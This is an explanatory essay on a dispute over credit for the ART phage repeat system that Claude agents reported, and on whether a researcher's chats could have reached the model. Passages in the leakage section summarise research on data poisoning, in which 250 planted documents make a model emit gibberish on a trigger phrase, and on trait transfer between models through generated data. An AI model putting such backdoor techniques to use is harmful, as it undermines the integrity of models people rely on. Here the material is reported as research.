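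Some coverage erred in the other direction. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), from Argentina, devoted its whole headline to Claude's find and Anthropic's attempts to understand it in the laboratory. The dispute appeared only at the end of the standfirst, where researchers "claim to have studied" the same structures since 2022. The headline is careful about the biology, describing the function as unknown. But anyone who read only the headline would not learn of the rival claim, which the Times had reported more than a week earlier. Perfil also applied the date for the enzymes to the structures, and so credited Mestre with an earlier date for the repeats than he had stated.

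Danish outlets do not seem to have played much part in any of this, although Mestre works in Copenhagen.

The stronger headlines probably didn't help Mestre. An accusation of theft is hard to prove, and he had said that he could not prove deliberate taking. It is also comparatively easy to answer, because if the public believes he is accusing Anthropic of taking his data, a statement that Claude never trained on user transcripts seems to settle the dispute. That statement would not affect his claim to have seen the repeats first, but fewer people would still be paying attention to it.

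### The argument that Anthropic owes an account

P. Z. Myers, an American biologist who writes the blog Pharyngula, had the fewest reservations about calling the discovery stolen. His post *The intellectual pick-pocket* (2026) opens with an imagined comparison in which a laboratory invites him to join and gives him access to its data. He talks with its members often and helps them write up their results, then suddenly publishes a grand paper of his own.

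Most scientists would feel that such a guest had behaved badly, even before anyone had proved that he copied. A similar expectation applies to peer review. A reviewer who receives a confidential manuscript and soon afterwards publishes the same finding will have to explain when the work began and what the records show, because only the reviewer knows what happened after the manuscript arrived. The reviewer may still be innocent, since rivals often work on the same problem.

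American courts reason similarly in copyright cases. Direct proof of copying is rare, so a court may infer copying from access to the earlier work together with telling similarities. The accused author can answer with evidence that they created the work independently. Copyright law does not govern a discovery about phage DNA, but the same reasoning applies. Mestre says that Claude had access to his drafts and that the findings are essentially the same. If both points are right, it seems fair to expect more than a bare denial from Anthropic, even without a finding of guilt.

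The best argument on the theft side is stronger without the word "theft". Anthropic held Mestre's drafts, profited from his subscription, and then announced a matching result that served its reputation. Mestre can show what he typed, but only Anthropic can examine what happened to the drafts before the announcement.

Myers's comparison is weaker in one respect, because his guest is a single person who remembers what he heard from the laboratory. The copy of Claude that helped with a dissertation in Copenhagen and the copies that searched the database in California were separate runs of a program, and what one run reads isn't automatically available to another. The comparison holds only if the drafts passed between them by some route, such as training, which Anthropic denies.

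But Anthropic invited the comparison by announcing that "Claude" had discovered an enzyme system, as if Claude were one scientist with one career. If Claude is a colleague who can earn credit for a discovery, people will ask what else it had been reading and whom it had been helping. The company can reply that each run is separate and that Claude is a tool, but then the discovery looks more like the work of the six people who signed the report. It is awkward for Anthropic to credit Claude as a colleague but call it a tool when the question is responsibility.

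The number of people who use Claude raises a more serious difficulty for the theft view. A peer reviewer sees only a few manuscripts a year, so a match between one of them and the reviewer's next paper is striking. But so many scientists use Claude that, whatever its agents found in a database of bacterial and phage proteins, there was a fair chance that some user had unpublished notes on it, particularly if Shipman is right that many specialists knew of these systems. That user would come forward, while the thousands whose notes matched nothing would have no reason to. We should expect to hear from somebody like Mestre whether or not any data leaked, so the match by itself is weak evidence of a leak.

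Yoon and colleagues describe session transcripts of the kind a court would want as evidence from an accused author, but the transcripts do not record what the model had learned before the sessions.

Coincidence is more likely when an assistant has many users, but the company still has a duty to explain a match. If such matches will keep occurring, a company that sells an assistant to scientists and also competes with them needs a way to explain each one, and the scientist concerned should be able to check the explanation. Anthropic's statement to the Times, as the newspapers quoted it, contained nothing that Mestre could compare with his own records.

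## The case that spotting a pattern is not yet a discovery

Some biologists would not call ART a discovery even if nobody in Copenhagen had ever studied it. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the gene-editing company Mammoth Biosciences, made the most widely shared version of this argument in a post on X. He wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

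His objection would apply equally to any human who reported the same array, including Mestre. If noticing the repeats doesn't count as a discovery, Mestre and Anthropic are disputing who took the first step towards a discovery that nobody has finished.

James O'Donnell quoted the post in an article that also appeared in Japanese, as MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. He asks readers to imagine searching a library of millions of DNA sequences, finding a strange one that encodes an interesting enzyme, working out what the enzyme does, and eventually making it do something useful. Claude's agents did not get far through these steps, since the enzyme was already known and they added a pattern around it. O'Donnell calls this help with laboratory grunt work. He also thinks that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is proper scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose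 chatbot. In his view, the companies caused much of the trouble by presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools, like microscopes. Once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they have to judge a useful but modest result as either a breakthrough or a failure.

The microscope comparison slightly understates the agents' role. Unlike a microscope, one of the agents chose what to look at and reported that something was unusual.

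### How much a pattern is worth

In 2018 Rotem Sorek's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel looked for unknown defence systems by finding genes that tend to sit near known defence genes. The group put more than two dozen of the best candidates into bacteria and confirmed ten. Most of the candidates failed, even though specialists had chosen them carefully. But the group tested only for defence, and some of the failures may do something else.

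Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why the difference between spotting a pattern and making a discovery matters more in biology than in mathematics. A mathematician or programmer can often check a candidate solution with almost no effort, so a machine can make progress just by generating huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Yoon and colleagues had argued that the scarce resource in genome mining is expert attention. If Zitnik is right, easing that scarcity will mostly add to the candidates waiting for laboratory tests.

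Harrington's own work shows how hard the later steps can be. In 2018 he and his colleagues in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley described Cas14, a group of very small CRISPR proteins, and showed that they cut single-stranded DNA. Two years later a team that included Virginijus Siksnys of Vilnius University showed that these proteins can also cut double-stranded DNA, an ability important for gene editing. A skilled group with a good laboratory had found only part of what the proteins could do. But few biologists would say that Cas14 remained undiscovered until 2020, so discovery can't require a complete account of function. Harrington presumably has a lower requirement in mind, such as one demonstrated mechanism.

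ART moved some way towards that standard in November. Eight weeks after the announcement, Keith Robison of the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), on his blog Omics! Omics!, that colleagues had tested the predicted enzymes and that several of them turn RNA into DNA. These enzymes worked on their own arrays, which suggests that the array's RNA can serve as their template. Ginkgo ran the experiment in its Cloud Lab, an automated laboratory that makes proteins or RNA from sequences customers send in and returns the measurements. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices.

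Robison's post is partly an advertisement for that service, but the result is not surprising, because the gene had always looked like one for a reverse transcriptase. A test-tube demonstration that the enzyme works also doesn't show what the phage gains from it. Many reverse transcriptases will copy almost any RNA under the right conditions, so the finding would mean more if these enzymes clearly preferred their own arrays to unrelated RNA.

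The low price weakens the claim that determining function is always the expensive part, at least for basic chemistry. It also raises the question of why Anthropic, which had its own laboratory, announced the system before running such a test.

Robison did not join the critics who faulted Anthropic for a lack of experiments. Many of his own early papers were purely computational, and the first contained more than 400 observations across many bacteria, far too many to test in the lab. This is a good defence of publishing the ART preprint, since other people can test a prediction only if they know about it, but it is a weaker defence of the headline.

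### Who received credit for CRISPR

Anthropic draws a comparison with CRISPR. An Osaka team led by Atsuo Nakata, with Yoshizumi Ishino as first author, reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987 after coming across them while sequencing a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Histories of CRISPR usually begin with this paper, but the large international prizes went to other people.

Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante in Spain, saw similar repeats in salt-loving microbes a few years later and kept working on them for over a decade. In 2003 he compared the spacers with sequences in public databases and found that some matched phages. He inferred that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Several journals rejected his paper before it came out in 2005, the same year two groups in France published similar matches. Mojica later shared major awards for his work, including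 the Albany Medical Center Prize in 2017.

Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco provided the experimental proof in 2007, working with the bacteria that make yoghurt. They showed that a bacterium which had acquired a spacer from a phage could resist that phage, and that it lost the resistance when they removed the spacer. Barrangou and Horvath shared a Canada Gairdner Award in 2016.

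Emmanuelle Charpentier and Doudna received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the editing tool. In 2012 they had shown that researchers could redirect the protein Cas9 by changing its guide RNA. Siksnys's group reached much the same result independently, and in early 2013 Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups reported editing human cells. The Nobel citation refers to "a method for genome editing" and does not mention the repeats or immunity. Popular accounts often give broader credit. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes Doudna as known for "co-inventing the CRISPR system", although bacteria had that system long before anyone studied it.

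Harrington is right about where most of the credit goes. Histories of CRISPR mention the people who first noticed the repeats, but much larger rewards went to those who explained or used them. Biologists still say that the Osaka team discovered the CRISPR repeats, and nobody objects, because the phrase describes only what the team found. If Anthropic did come first, it could say in the same sense that Claude discovered the ART repeats. The problem is the comparison with CRISPR, which suggests that ART has some of the importance that CRISPR gained only through twenty-five years of later work by others.

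Mojica's link to immunity counts against Harrington, though, because it also came from spotting a pattern. Mojica worked out the probable function by comparing sequences on a computer, without running a decisive experiment. If the units of an ART array turned out to match some other piece of DNA or RNA, an agent could in principle find the match the same way, and so make the kind of contribution that Harrington values.

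Retrons are a closer precedent, since they too are built around a reverse transcriptase. In 1984 a group that included Masayori and Sumiko Inouye found a strange small DNA in a soil bacterium. Biologists traced it to a reverse transcriptase in 1989 but did not establish until 2020 that retrons defend bacteria against phages. They still date the discovery to the 1980s. However, the Inouyes had isolated a molecule from cells, which is a stronger basis for claiming a discovery than an arrangement of genes in a database. For ART, the nearest equivalent is the short RNAs that appear during infection.

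The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn described a similar difficulty with the discovery of oxygen in 1962. Joseph Priestley collected the gas but took it for ordinary air with something removed, and Antoine Lavoisier later worked out more or less what it was. Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both that it exists and what it is. Because this takes time, he thought it was a mistake to look for a single moment or discoverer. Most of the argument over the word "discovery" in the ART case comes from treating the recognition that something exists as a complete discovery.

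### TIGR-Tas, a repeat array with a mechanism

Zhang's group provides a recent example of a fuller discovery. Zhang told MIT News that his team explores natural diversity "to find new biological mechanisms", and the group reported one when it published TIGR-Tas in February 2025.

The search began much as the ART search did, with a computer and a large collection of proteins. The researchers took the part of Cas9 that holds its guide RNA and looked for proteins with a similar shape. This led them to IS110, an enzyme that moves pieces of DNA around the genome. Other scientists had already shown that it uses an RNA guide. Starting from IS110, the researchers searched again and sorted the results with an AI model trained on protein sequences. One group of proteins stood out because their genes lay beside regularly spaced repeats.

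At that point Zhang's team knew roughly as much about TIGR-Tas as Claude's agents knew about ART when they filed their report. The team then showed that the array produces RNAs 36 letters long, that these RNAs guide the proteins to matching DNA, and that some of the proteins cut it. The team also reprogrammed the system to cut chosen sites in human cells, whereas nobody has yet found a target for ART.

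Even so, Zhang's team explained how TIGR-Tas works without establishing what it does for the phages that carry it, so knowing a system's natural purpose can't be a requirement for a discovery either. A fair standard might be that someone has shown at least one thing the parts do together. Ginkgo's result may come close to meeting that standard, though the partner gene still has no known role.

A group that follows this standard and waits until it understands a mechanism may lose the public claim to a rival who announces the pattern first. Zhang's group could risk waiting because it had the staff to finish quickly, but a doctoral student often cannot work that fast.

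### How much of the find was Claude's

Harrington accepts that an AI could one day make a real discovery, which some philosophers would deny. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a view they call Cognitivism, which holds that a discoverer needs capacities such as broad understanding or awareness of its own thinking. AI systems lack these capacities, so on this view they can never be discoverers. Duede and Friedman reject Cognitivism and hold that discovery depends on successfully crossing gaps in knowledge. If they are right, Claude's lack of a human mind does not settle whether it made a discovery. That depends on what Claude did and what people did for it.

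Anthropic has described that division in several ways.

| Source | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Opening of the announcement | Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" |
| Same announcement, on the group's methods | Agents collaborate with people "in every step of the process" |
| Another Anthropic statement | Human involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" |
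| Dario Amodei on X | Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely" |
| Technical report | Agents ran the first phase alone; the authors directed the analysis in the second |
| Anthropic, as 张 paraphrases it | The AI only retrieved data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses |

Some of these differences are harmless. The line about every step describes how the group wants to work in general, and people can direct a project at a high level while taking part in it. It is clear who does the laboratory work, since Bot Mutiny quotes the company saying human scientists perform all of it.

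The third statement is harder to defend. It mentions the lab, and the first phase included no laboratory work, so it must refer to the whole project. But the authors also directed the second phase of the analysis, which was neither the initial prompt nor lab work. Amodei's "mostly, though not entirely" is vaguer and therefore safer. The version in Science and Technology Daily is the most modest, and it leaves out the most interesting part of the agent's work, which was following up something the search had not been set up to find.

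Yoon and colleagues use "discover" in their title, but in the abstract they conclude that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". Harrington could probably agree with that, because it credits Claude with starting a discovery and leaves credit for the rest to whoever finishes the work.

Ilya Finkelstein, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies CRISPR, has pointed to the authors' expertise. This matters because few people are better qualified to find a system like ART. Matthew Durrant, Nicholas Perry and Januka Athukoralage, three of the six authors, had worked on IS110, the same enzyme that later led Zhang's group to TIGR-Tas. In 2024 they and their colleagues at the Arc Institute in California showed that IS110 is guided by an RNA encoded in the non-coding DNA at the edge of its own gene. So they had already helped find a programmable system in the kind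 of place where Claude's agent found the repeats. Peter Yoon, the first author, had searched for ancestors of CRISPR proteins in Doudna's laboratory.

Researchers who never touch a search while it runs can still contribute a good deal before and after it. They chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, and somebody had to build the system in which the agents worked. When the 19 reports came back, the researchers could tell which one deserved months of attention, and a less experienced reader might have picked another. The abstract places ART "among the top candidates", so the agents had evidently rated it well, but people decided to base a paper on it.

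Their knowledge may also have entered the model. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If that team taught the model what makes a stretch of DNA interesting, the agent's judgement partly reflects theirs. It is unclear whether this training came early enough to affect the version of Claude that ran the search.

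The reply is that none of this identified ART. The authors could choose the enzyme family, but according to the technical report they did not tell an agent which cluster to examine or to fetch the DNA next to one unusual gene. If a professor told a student to survey reverse transcriptases and the student found ART, the student would ordinarily get most of the credit for noticing it. The professor's expertise would not reduce that credit, though it would usually earn the professor a place on the paper. Journals do not accept AI systems as authors, so the list of six names cannot show how the work was divided between the researchers and the AI.

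The reply seems right about the narrow act of noticing the repeats, and Finkelstein's point seems right about most of the work around it. How much of the first phase his point covers depends largely on the opening prompt. A request for new reverse transcriptase systems leaves the agent to decide what to look at, while a suggestion to check nearby non-coding DNA would have given it the insight from IS110 directly.

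Anthropic could test this by running the search ten more times with the same version of Claude, no internet access and a prompt from someone who knows little about these enzymes. If the agents found ART in several of those runs, the authors' expertise would matter less to the finding than Finkelstein suggests. If they never found it, the people who wrote the original prompt would deserve more credit than Anthropic has given them.

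## Whether Mestre's conversations with Claude could have reached the model

Claude deserves credit for noticing the repeats only if it had not already learned about them from Mestre's team. It is natural to suspect a connection, because the team's drafts and analyses were on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic's model did the search. Mestre's chats could have helped Claude find ART only if someone included their text in a training dataset, an employee read it and acted on it, or software carried it from one session into another.

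### What Anthropic denied

In its September statement to The New York Times, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". The company added that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts.

The first part covers all users, so if it is accurate, Mestre's type of account doesn't matter. It is less clear which Claude models it covers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it listed data from users who had opted in among its training sources. If that data included conversations, as seems likely, the denial can't be true of every Claude model. Anthropic presumably meant Claude Mythos 5, which matters most here because it ran the search.

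Earlier models could still have passed on information indirectly, because AI companies often train new models partly on text written by older ones. In 2025 a group that included researchers at Anthropic showed that odd traits can pass between models this way. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the same original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A fact about phage DNA is much more specific than a fondness for owls, so this route seems unlikely. But Anthropic's sentence would be literally true even if information had travelled this way.

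Anthropic also had at most four days to investigate, since it announced ART on 23 September and the Times published the company's denial on the 27th. To search the training data for Mestre's text, Anthropic would have needed to know what text to look for. It more likely relied on its records of which datasets went into the model. Those records are good evidence, but they would not reveal a mislabelled dataset.

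### Which chats Anthropic may use for training

In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for personal accounts to let it train on chats if a setting in the user's account allows this. Until then it had trained on chats only in special cases, such as when a user sent one in with feedback. Existing users received a notice with the setting already switched on and had until 8 October to decide.

| Type of account | May Anthropic train on the chats? |
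|---|---|
| Personal (Free, Pro and Max), including coding sessions | Yes, if the user's setting allows it |
| Business, university and government contracts | No, by default |
| API, through which programmers connect their own software to Claude | No, by default |

Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and otherwise applies its older 30-day limit to chats the user deletes. Even if the user doesn't allow training, Anthropic may use chats that the user rates or that its safety systems flag. A discussion of phage biology might occasionally set off a filter for dangerous virology, though Anthropic would more likely use a flagged chat to improve the filter than to teach Claude biology.

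Anthropic said it would not train on the raw files that Claude opens through a connected service such as Google Drive, unless someone copies their content into the chat. Mestre says Claude could reach his team's project files and Slack messages. The rule should keep the files themselves out of the training data, but Claude's answers are part of the chat, and a summary of a file may well repeat its main finding.

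Recul, relaying CNN's report, describes Mestre's account as private, which suggests a personal plan rather than a university contract. It does not say whether he allowed his chats to be used for training. The Times reported that his team had shared unpublished information with Claude, so a colleague who left the training setting on could have exposed a draft that Mestre himself had protected.

The new terms apply only to chats that a user starts or reopens after accepting them. Mestre used Claude for about three years, so the terms did not allow Anthropic to train on most of what he typed unless he reopened old chats. People do reopen old chats when writing a dissertation, so those from before autumn 2025 can't all be ruled out, but the later ones matter most.

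The window for a chat to enter the training data closes at the model's training cut-off, the date of its newest training data. The abstract by Yoon and colleagues names Mythos 5 but does not give a cut-off. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on web text up to March 2025 and released it two months later. If the gap was similarly short for Mythos 5, its data could run to late 2025 or early 2026, leaving a few months when a chat about the repeats could have qualified for training. If its data ended before autumn 2025, there was almost no window. A cut-off usually refers to web text, and companies add other material later, so Anthropic would have to publish dates for both to settle the question.

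### What a model retains from a draft

Suppose one of Mestre's draft chapters did enter the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable. The model doesn't keep a separate copy of the text. If a passage recurs often enough, the adjustments add up and the model can recite it. A passage that occurs once has a small effect, and later training on other text partly undoes it.

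A 50,000-word draft has about 70,000 tokens. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a draft of that length would make up roughly one part in 200 million of its training data.

Several studies have measured how much training data language models can reproduce. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could reproduce at least 1% of its training data word for word. Models reproduced more when they were larger and when a passage appeared more often in the training data. In the same year Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models generate a passage that appears ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. In January 2026 researchers at Stanford got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, but copies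 of that book and quotations from it are common online.

A model would therefore rarely reproduce the text of a draft that appeared only once in its training data. But students tend to paste a dissertation chapter into a chatbot again after each revision, and the discussion repeats its main points. Companies remove duplicates before training, but exact copies are easier to catch than reworded ones. So the data could contain a chapter on ART twenty times in slightly different forms.

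Rewording also helps a model learn the content rather than the exact wording. In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one version, the models correctly answered about 10% of questions about people they had not practised on. With several versions of each biography, worded and ordered differently, the figure rose above 95%. These were small models that saw the biographies many times, so the percentages don't apply to Claude, but varied wording probably still helps.

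Mestre's worry would be justified if training had made Claude even slightly more likely to look beside the reverse transcriptases of jumbo phages, or to treat a repeat there as important. Claude would not need to have memorised anything word for word. There is some evidence that a small amount of text can change a model's behaviour. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents did not work reliably.

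The researchers designed those documents to teach one simple response, and a tendency to single out a certain kind of phage DNA is presumably harder to teach by accident. In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues tested something closer to Mestre's case by adding passages of invented facts to a language model's training data. Each time the model was trained on a passage, the right answers became slightly more probable, but the effect faded as training continued. The study measured knowledge of facts, and it is unclear whether a single draft could change what a model singles out as interesting.

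A draft's influence also depends on the stage of training in which it is used. Companies usually train a model first on a very large amount of general text, then on a much smaller set of material that teaches it how to respond. Conversations suit the later stage. A draft would make up a larger share of the text there, and less training would follow to weaken its effect, so one part in 200 million may understate its influence.

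### Staff access and memory between sessions

*Media Monitor* relays a suspicion that Anthropic's team learned from Mestre's conversations without the model being trained on them. An employee would have had to open the chats, realise that an array beside a known enzyme was important, and use this in the search or pass it on. Anthropic's privacy rules bar staff from reading chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and safety reviews. The company also studies how people use Claude through a tool called Clio, which sorts conversations by topic and shows staff summaries of whole groups. One laboratory's work on a family of phage enzymes should be too small a group to appear in them.

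Anthropic's denial covers its molecular biology team, but it isn't clear who belongs to that team. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein counted four senior molecular biologists among the paper's six authors, so the denial might not cover the other two. Anthropic's announcement described a team that also trains Claude in biology. If the denial refers to that whole team, it covers the people most likely to have misused a chat, but if it refers only to the biologists, it leaves out colleagues who prepared the training data. There is no evidence that any of these people read Mestre's chats. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating that nobody who worked on the search had access to them.

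A tip from a staff member would also have had to reach the project, most obviously through the opening prompt, so the prompt's exact wording is worth checking for any mention of jumbo phages or repeats. Even if it mentions neither, someone who knew of Mestre's work could have recognised ART in the agents' reports and given it more attention than the rest. Claude would then still have found the repeats independently, and only the decision to pursue them would have drawn on Mestre's work.

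Claude's memory feature is an unlikely explanation for ART. The feature saves notes on a user's earlier chats and inserts them into the same user's later ones. It doesn't alter the model or give the notes to other users, so an agent in Anthropic's search could have received notes from Mestre's account only by mistake. A similar mistake happened in March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a biologist's notes had reached a session that was examining his own enzymes. The session transcript should also show any notes the agent received.

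### Public sources

An independent discovery requires much less. The phage genomes had to be in public databases, and an agent had to fetch the DNA beside the enzyme and recognise a repeat in it. The published account of the search supports all of this.

Claude may also have picked up a hint from something public, which would be neither a leak from the chats nor a fully independent find. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) describes a September court filing in which Anthropic argued that it could not train a general-purpose model without collecting essentially all publicly available text. The case concerns song lyrics, but the same collection would include any public traces left by the specialists who, according to Seth Shipman, already knew of these systems.

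Training data collected from the web could include chats. In 2025 hundreds of Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results after users created links to share them. If someone in Copenhagen had sent a colleague such a link, the conversation could have entered the training data as an ordinary web page. Anthropic might not have counted that page as a user transcript, and its dataset records would probably list it as web text.

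### Weighing the evidence

A sensible way to compare the explanations is to ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if the chats had reached the model, and how probable it would be if they had not. Only the ratio of the two matters:

odds of a leak after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence given a leak ÷ probability of the evidence given no leak)

The transcript in which an agent reads the DNA and notices the repeats is only weak evidence against a leak. Such a record has to exist if there was no leak, because that is how the agent found the repeats, but it is almost as likely if there was one. Even if a leak had given the model a vague sense that these enzymes were worth examining, it would still have needed to fetch the DNA and count the units for its report. Recul notes that the agent called the DNA "spectacular", which it could have written either way. If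 a reader starts with a 10% chance of a leak, and thinks that such a transcript is certain without one and 95% likely with one, the estimate drops only to about 9.5%.

Yoon and colleagues' evidence about internal signals has the same weakness, because the signals would respond to the repeats no matter what led the agent to that DNA. The match between ART and Mestre's findings is also weak evidence for which explanation is right, because so many scientists use Claude that some coincidences are likely.

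The record from before the agent saw the repeats could be more useful. If the model had a strong memory of Mestre's drafts, agents would probably have turned to jumbo phages early and in several sessions. Instead, one agent reportedly found the array incidentally while examining an unusual enzyme. This is more consistent with no leak, though a faint memory might produce much the same record. Anthropic has 949 sessions on file and could count how many involved a turn to jumbo phages before any agent had reported the array.

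Another check is whether any agent called the enzymes "jumbotrons", as Mestre's team did. One might guess that an agent had a 5% chance of using the word if the model had learned from the drafts, and a 0.2% chance if it had not, since anyone can combine "jumbo" with "retron". On these guesses, finding the word would raise the 10% estimate to about 74%. Not finding it would hardly change the estimate, because a model can learn from a draft without picking up its slang.

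Anthropic's denial is probably better evidence for choosing between the explanations than anything the agents wrote. If the company knew it had trained on Mestre's chats, denying it would be a serious risk, because employees could contradict it and European data-protection authorities could demand its records. A deliberate lie therefore seems unlikely, but an honest mistake is easier to imagine, given how little time the company had. There was also only a short period in which the model could have been trained on chats about the repeats, and a draft usually affects a model only slightly. Claude therefore more likely than not found ART without Mestre's chats, but it is hard to be much more confident while the company's word is the main evidence against a leak.

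### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to search the training data. Mestre could give his chats to an independent auditor, who would pick out distinctive items such as database identifiers of particular phages, the team's nickname and strings of about a dozen words. Anthropic would then look for them in everything it used to train Mythos 5, including data from later training stages and text written by earlier models. A match would show that the chats reached the training data, but not that they affected the model's search. If Anthropic found no match, direct training on the chats would be very unlikely, although a loose paraphrase could go undetected.

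OpenAI has already investigated a similar complaint. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in Science, describes the case. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the extensive work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI said its investigation had ruled out their recent Codex activity. The company was investigating itself, and its answer did not cover older sessions. Still, it checked the activity of two named users, and a similar check would be more useful to Mestre than a general statement about all transcripts.

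Mestre could begin part of this himself, because European data-protection law, which applies in Denmark, lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and what it uses that data for. He should at least get a copy of his chats, and he might also learn whether and when his setting allowed training. His colleagues could make the same request for their accounts.

Outsiders cannot easily replace the audit with statistics. Membership inference, a method for determining from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, works poorly on large language models. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong version in 2025 on models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also had to train many comparison models, which nobody outside Anthropic could do for Mythos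 5.

Another test is to ask Mythos 5 what lies beside the enzyme's gene without showing it the DNA. The model would need to work offline so that it could not find the news coverage. Even a correct answer would not show where the model had learned about ART, since its training data might have included the phage genomes themselves. Testers could address this by comparing its answers about phages that Mestre discussed with Claude with its answers about similar phages that he never mentioned. If it did much better on the first group, that would be hard to explain without his chats or some other text from his team. It would be best to fix the list of phages and the scoring before asking any questions.

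The last test is to repeat the search with a model that cannot have learned from the chats. Claude Opus 4 would be a candidate if Mestre's records show that his team first wrote about the repeats after that model's training ended. A model from another company would also work if it dates from before September 2026 and his team had not shared the same drafts with it. Downloadable models are especially convenient because outsiders can confirm that nobody has changed them since. Cost should not be a serious obstacle. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, the 215.6 million tokens of the original search would cost roughly $1,100 to $5,400.

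If such a model reported ART, that would show an AI can find the system without Mestre's drafts, so a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery. It would not prove that Mythos 5 found ART without the drafts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be too weak to notice the array. The researchers could check this by hiding a few repeat arrays of similar length beside other enzymes in the database. If the older model found those but repeatedly missed ART, the suspicion about Mythos 5 would deserve more weight.

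## Who gets credit when the earlier work is unpublished

If Mestre's dates are right and Claude found ART without using his chats, two groups made the same finding independently, and the earlier one hadn't published it. Vale and Hyman point out in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (2016) that priority emerges over years as researchers credit one another in papers and at meetings. No court decides what credit each group is owed. The only appointed judges are prize committees, which consider a tiny fraction of all research.

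Most researchers follow two rules. Credit goes to whoever makes a finding public first, and anyone who knows of earlier work must acknowledge it, even if it is unpublished. The rules seldom conflict, because the people who find something first usually publish first, but in the ART case they favour different people.

### Discoveries made more than once

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of "multiples", cases in which people independently made similar discoveries. Some are nearly simultaneous, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeats what somebody found years before. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge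 and tools exist and enough people are studying the problem. He showed that scholars had been rediscovering this theory for centuries, so it is a multiple too.

He had gone further in 1961. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation. This is difficult to test because, when a discovery has a single author, one can always suppose that rivals were close and gave up when the paper came out.

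The weaker claim is enough for ART. The phage genomes were public, software for finding repeats was decades old, and several laboratories were interested in bacterial reverse transcriptases. Merton would probably have expected more than one group to find the array. On his view, being first also matters less than it might seem from the dispute, because whichever group was first, Copenhagen or Anthropic, brought the finding forward by perhaps a few years.

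Merton observed that few scientists react calmly when they learn that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. Mestre's position is in one way worse, because he believes he was first, but any paper he publishes now will look like the rediscovery.

### Disclosure and validation

Vale and Hyman start from Merton's comparison of discoveries to property. A discovery at first belongs to the scientist alone, but while it stays private it does little for the scientist's reputation or for anyone else. The scientist therefore gives it to the research community and expects recognition in return. Vale and Hyman divide this exchange into disclosure, which makes the finding public on a particular date, and validation, in which other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. Validation can take years, and often takes longest for the most novel work.

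The exchange is why scientists reward publication as well as discovery. In the 1770s and early 1780s the English physicist Henry Cavendish worked out the electrical laws now named after Coulomb and Ohm, but he left them in his notebooks. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published the notebooks in 1879, physicists had long since learned the laws from other people. Historians credit Cavendish for what he knew, but the laws kept their names.

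A public date is also easy to check, and the rule stops people from claiming afterwards that they already knew. But the rule rewards haste. Vale and Hyman reject the strict version, "winner takes all", which they trace to François Arago, secretary of the French Academy of Sciences in the early nineteenth century. They note that groups often share credit even when their papers came out at different times, and that in the long run the quality of the work matters as much as the date.

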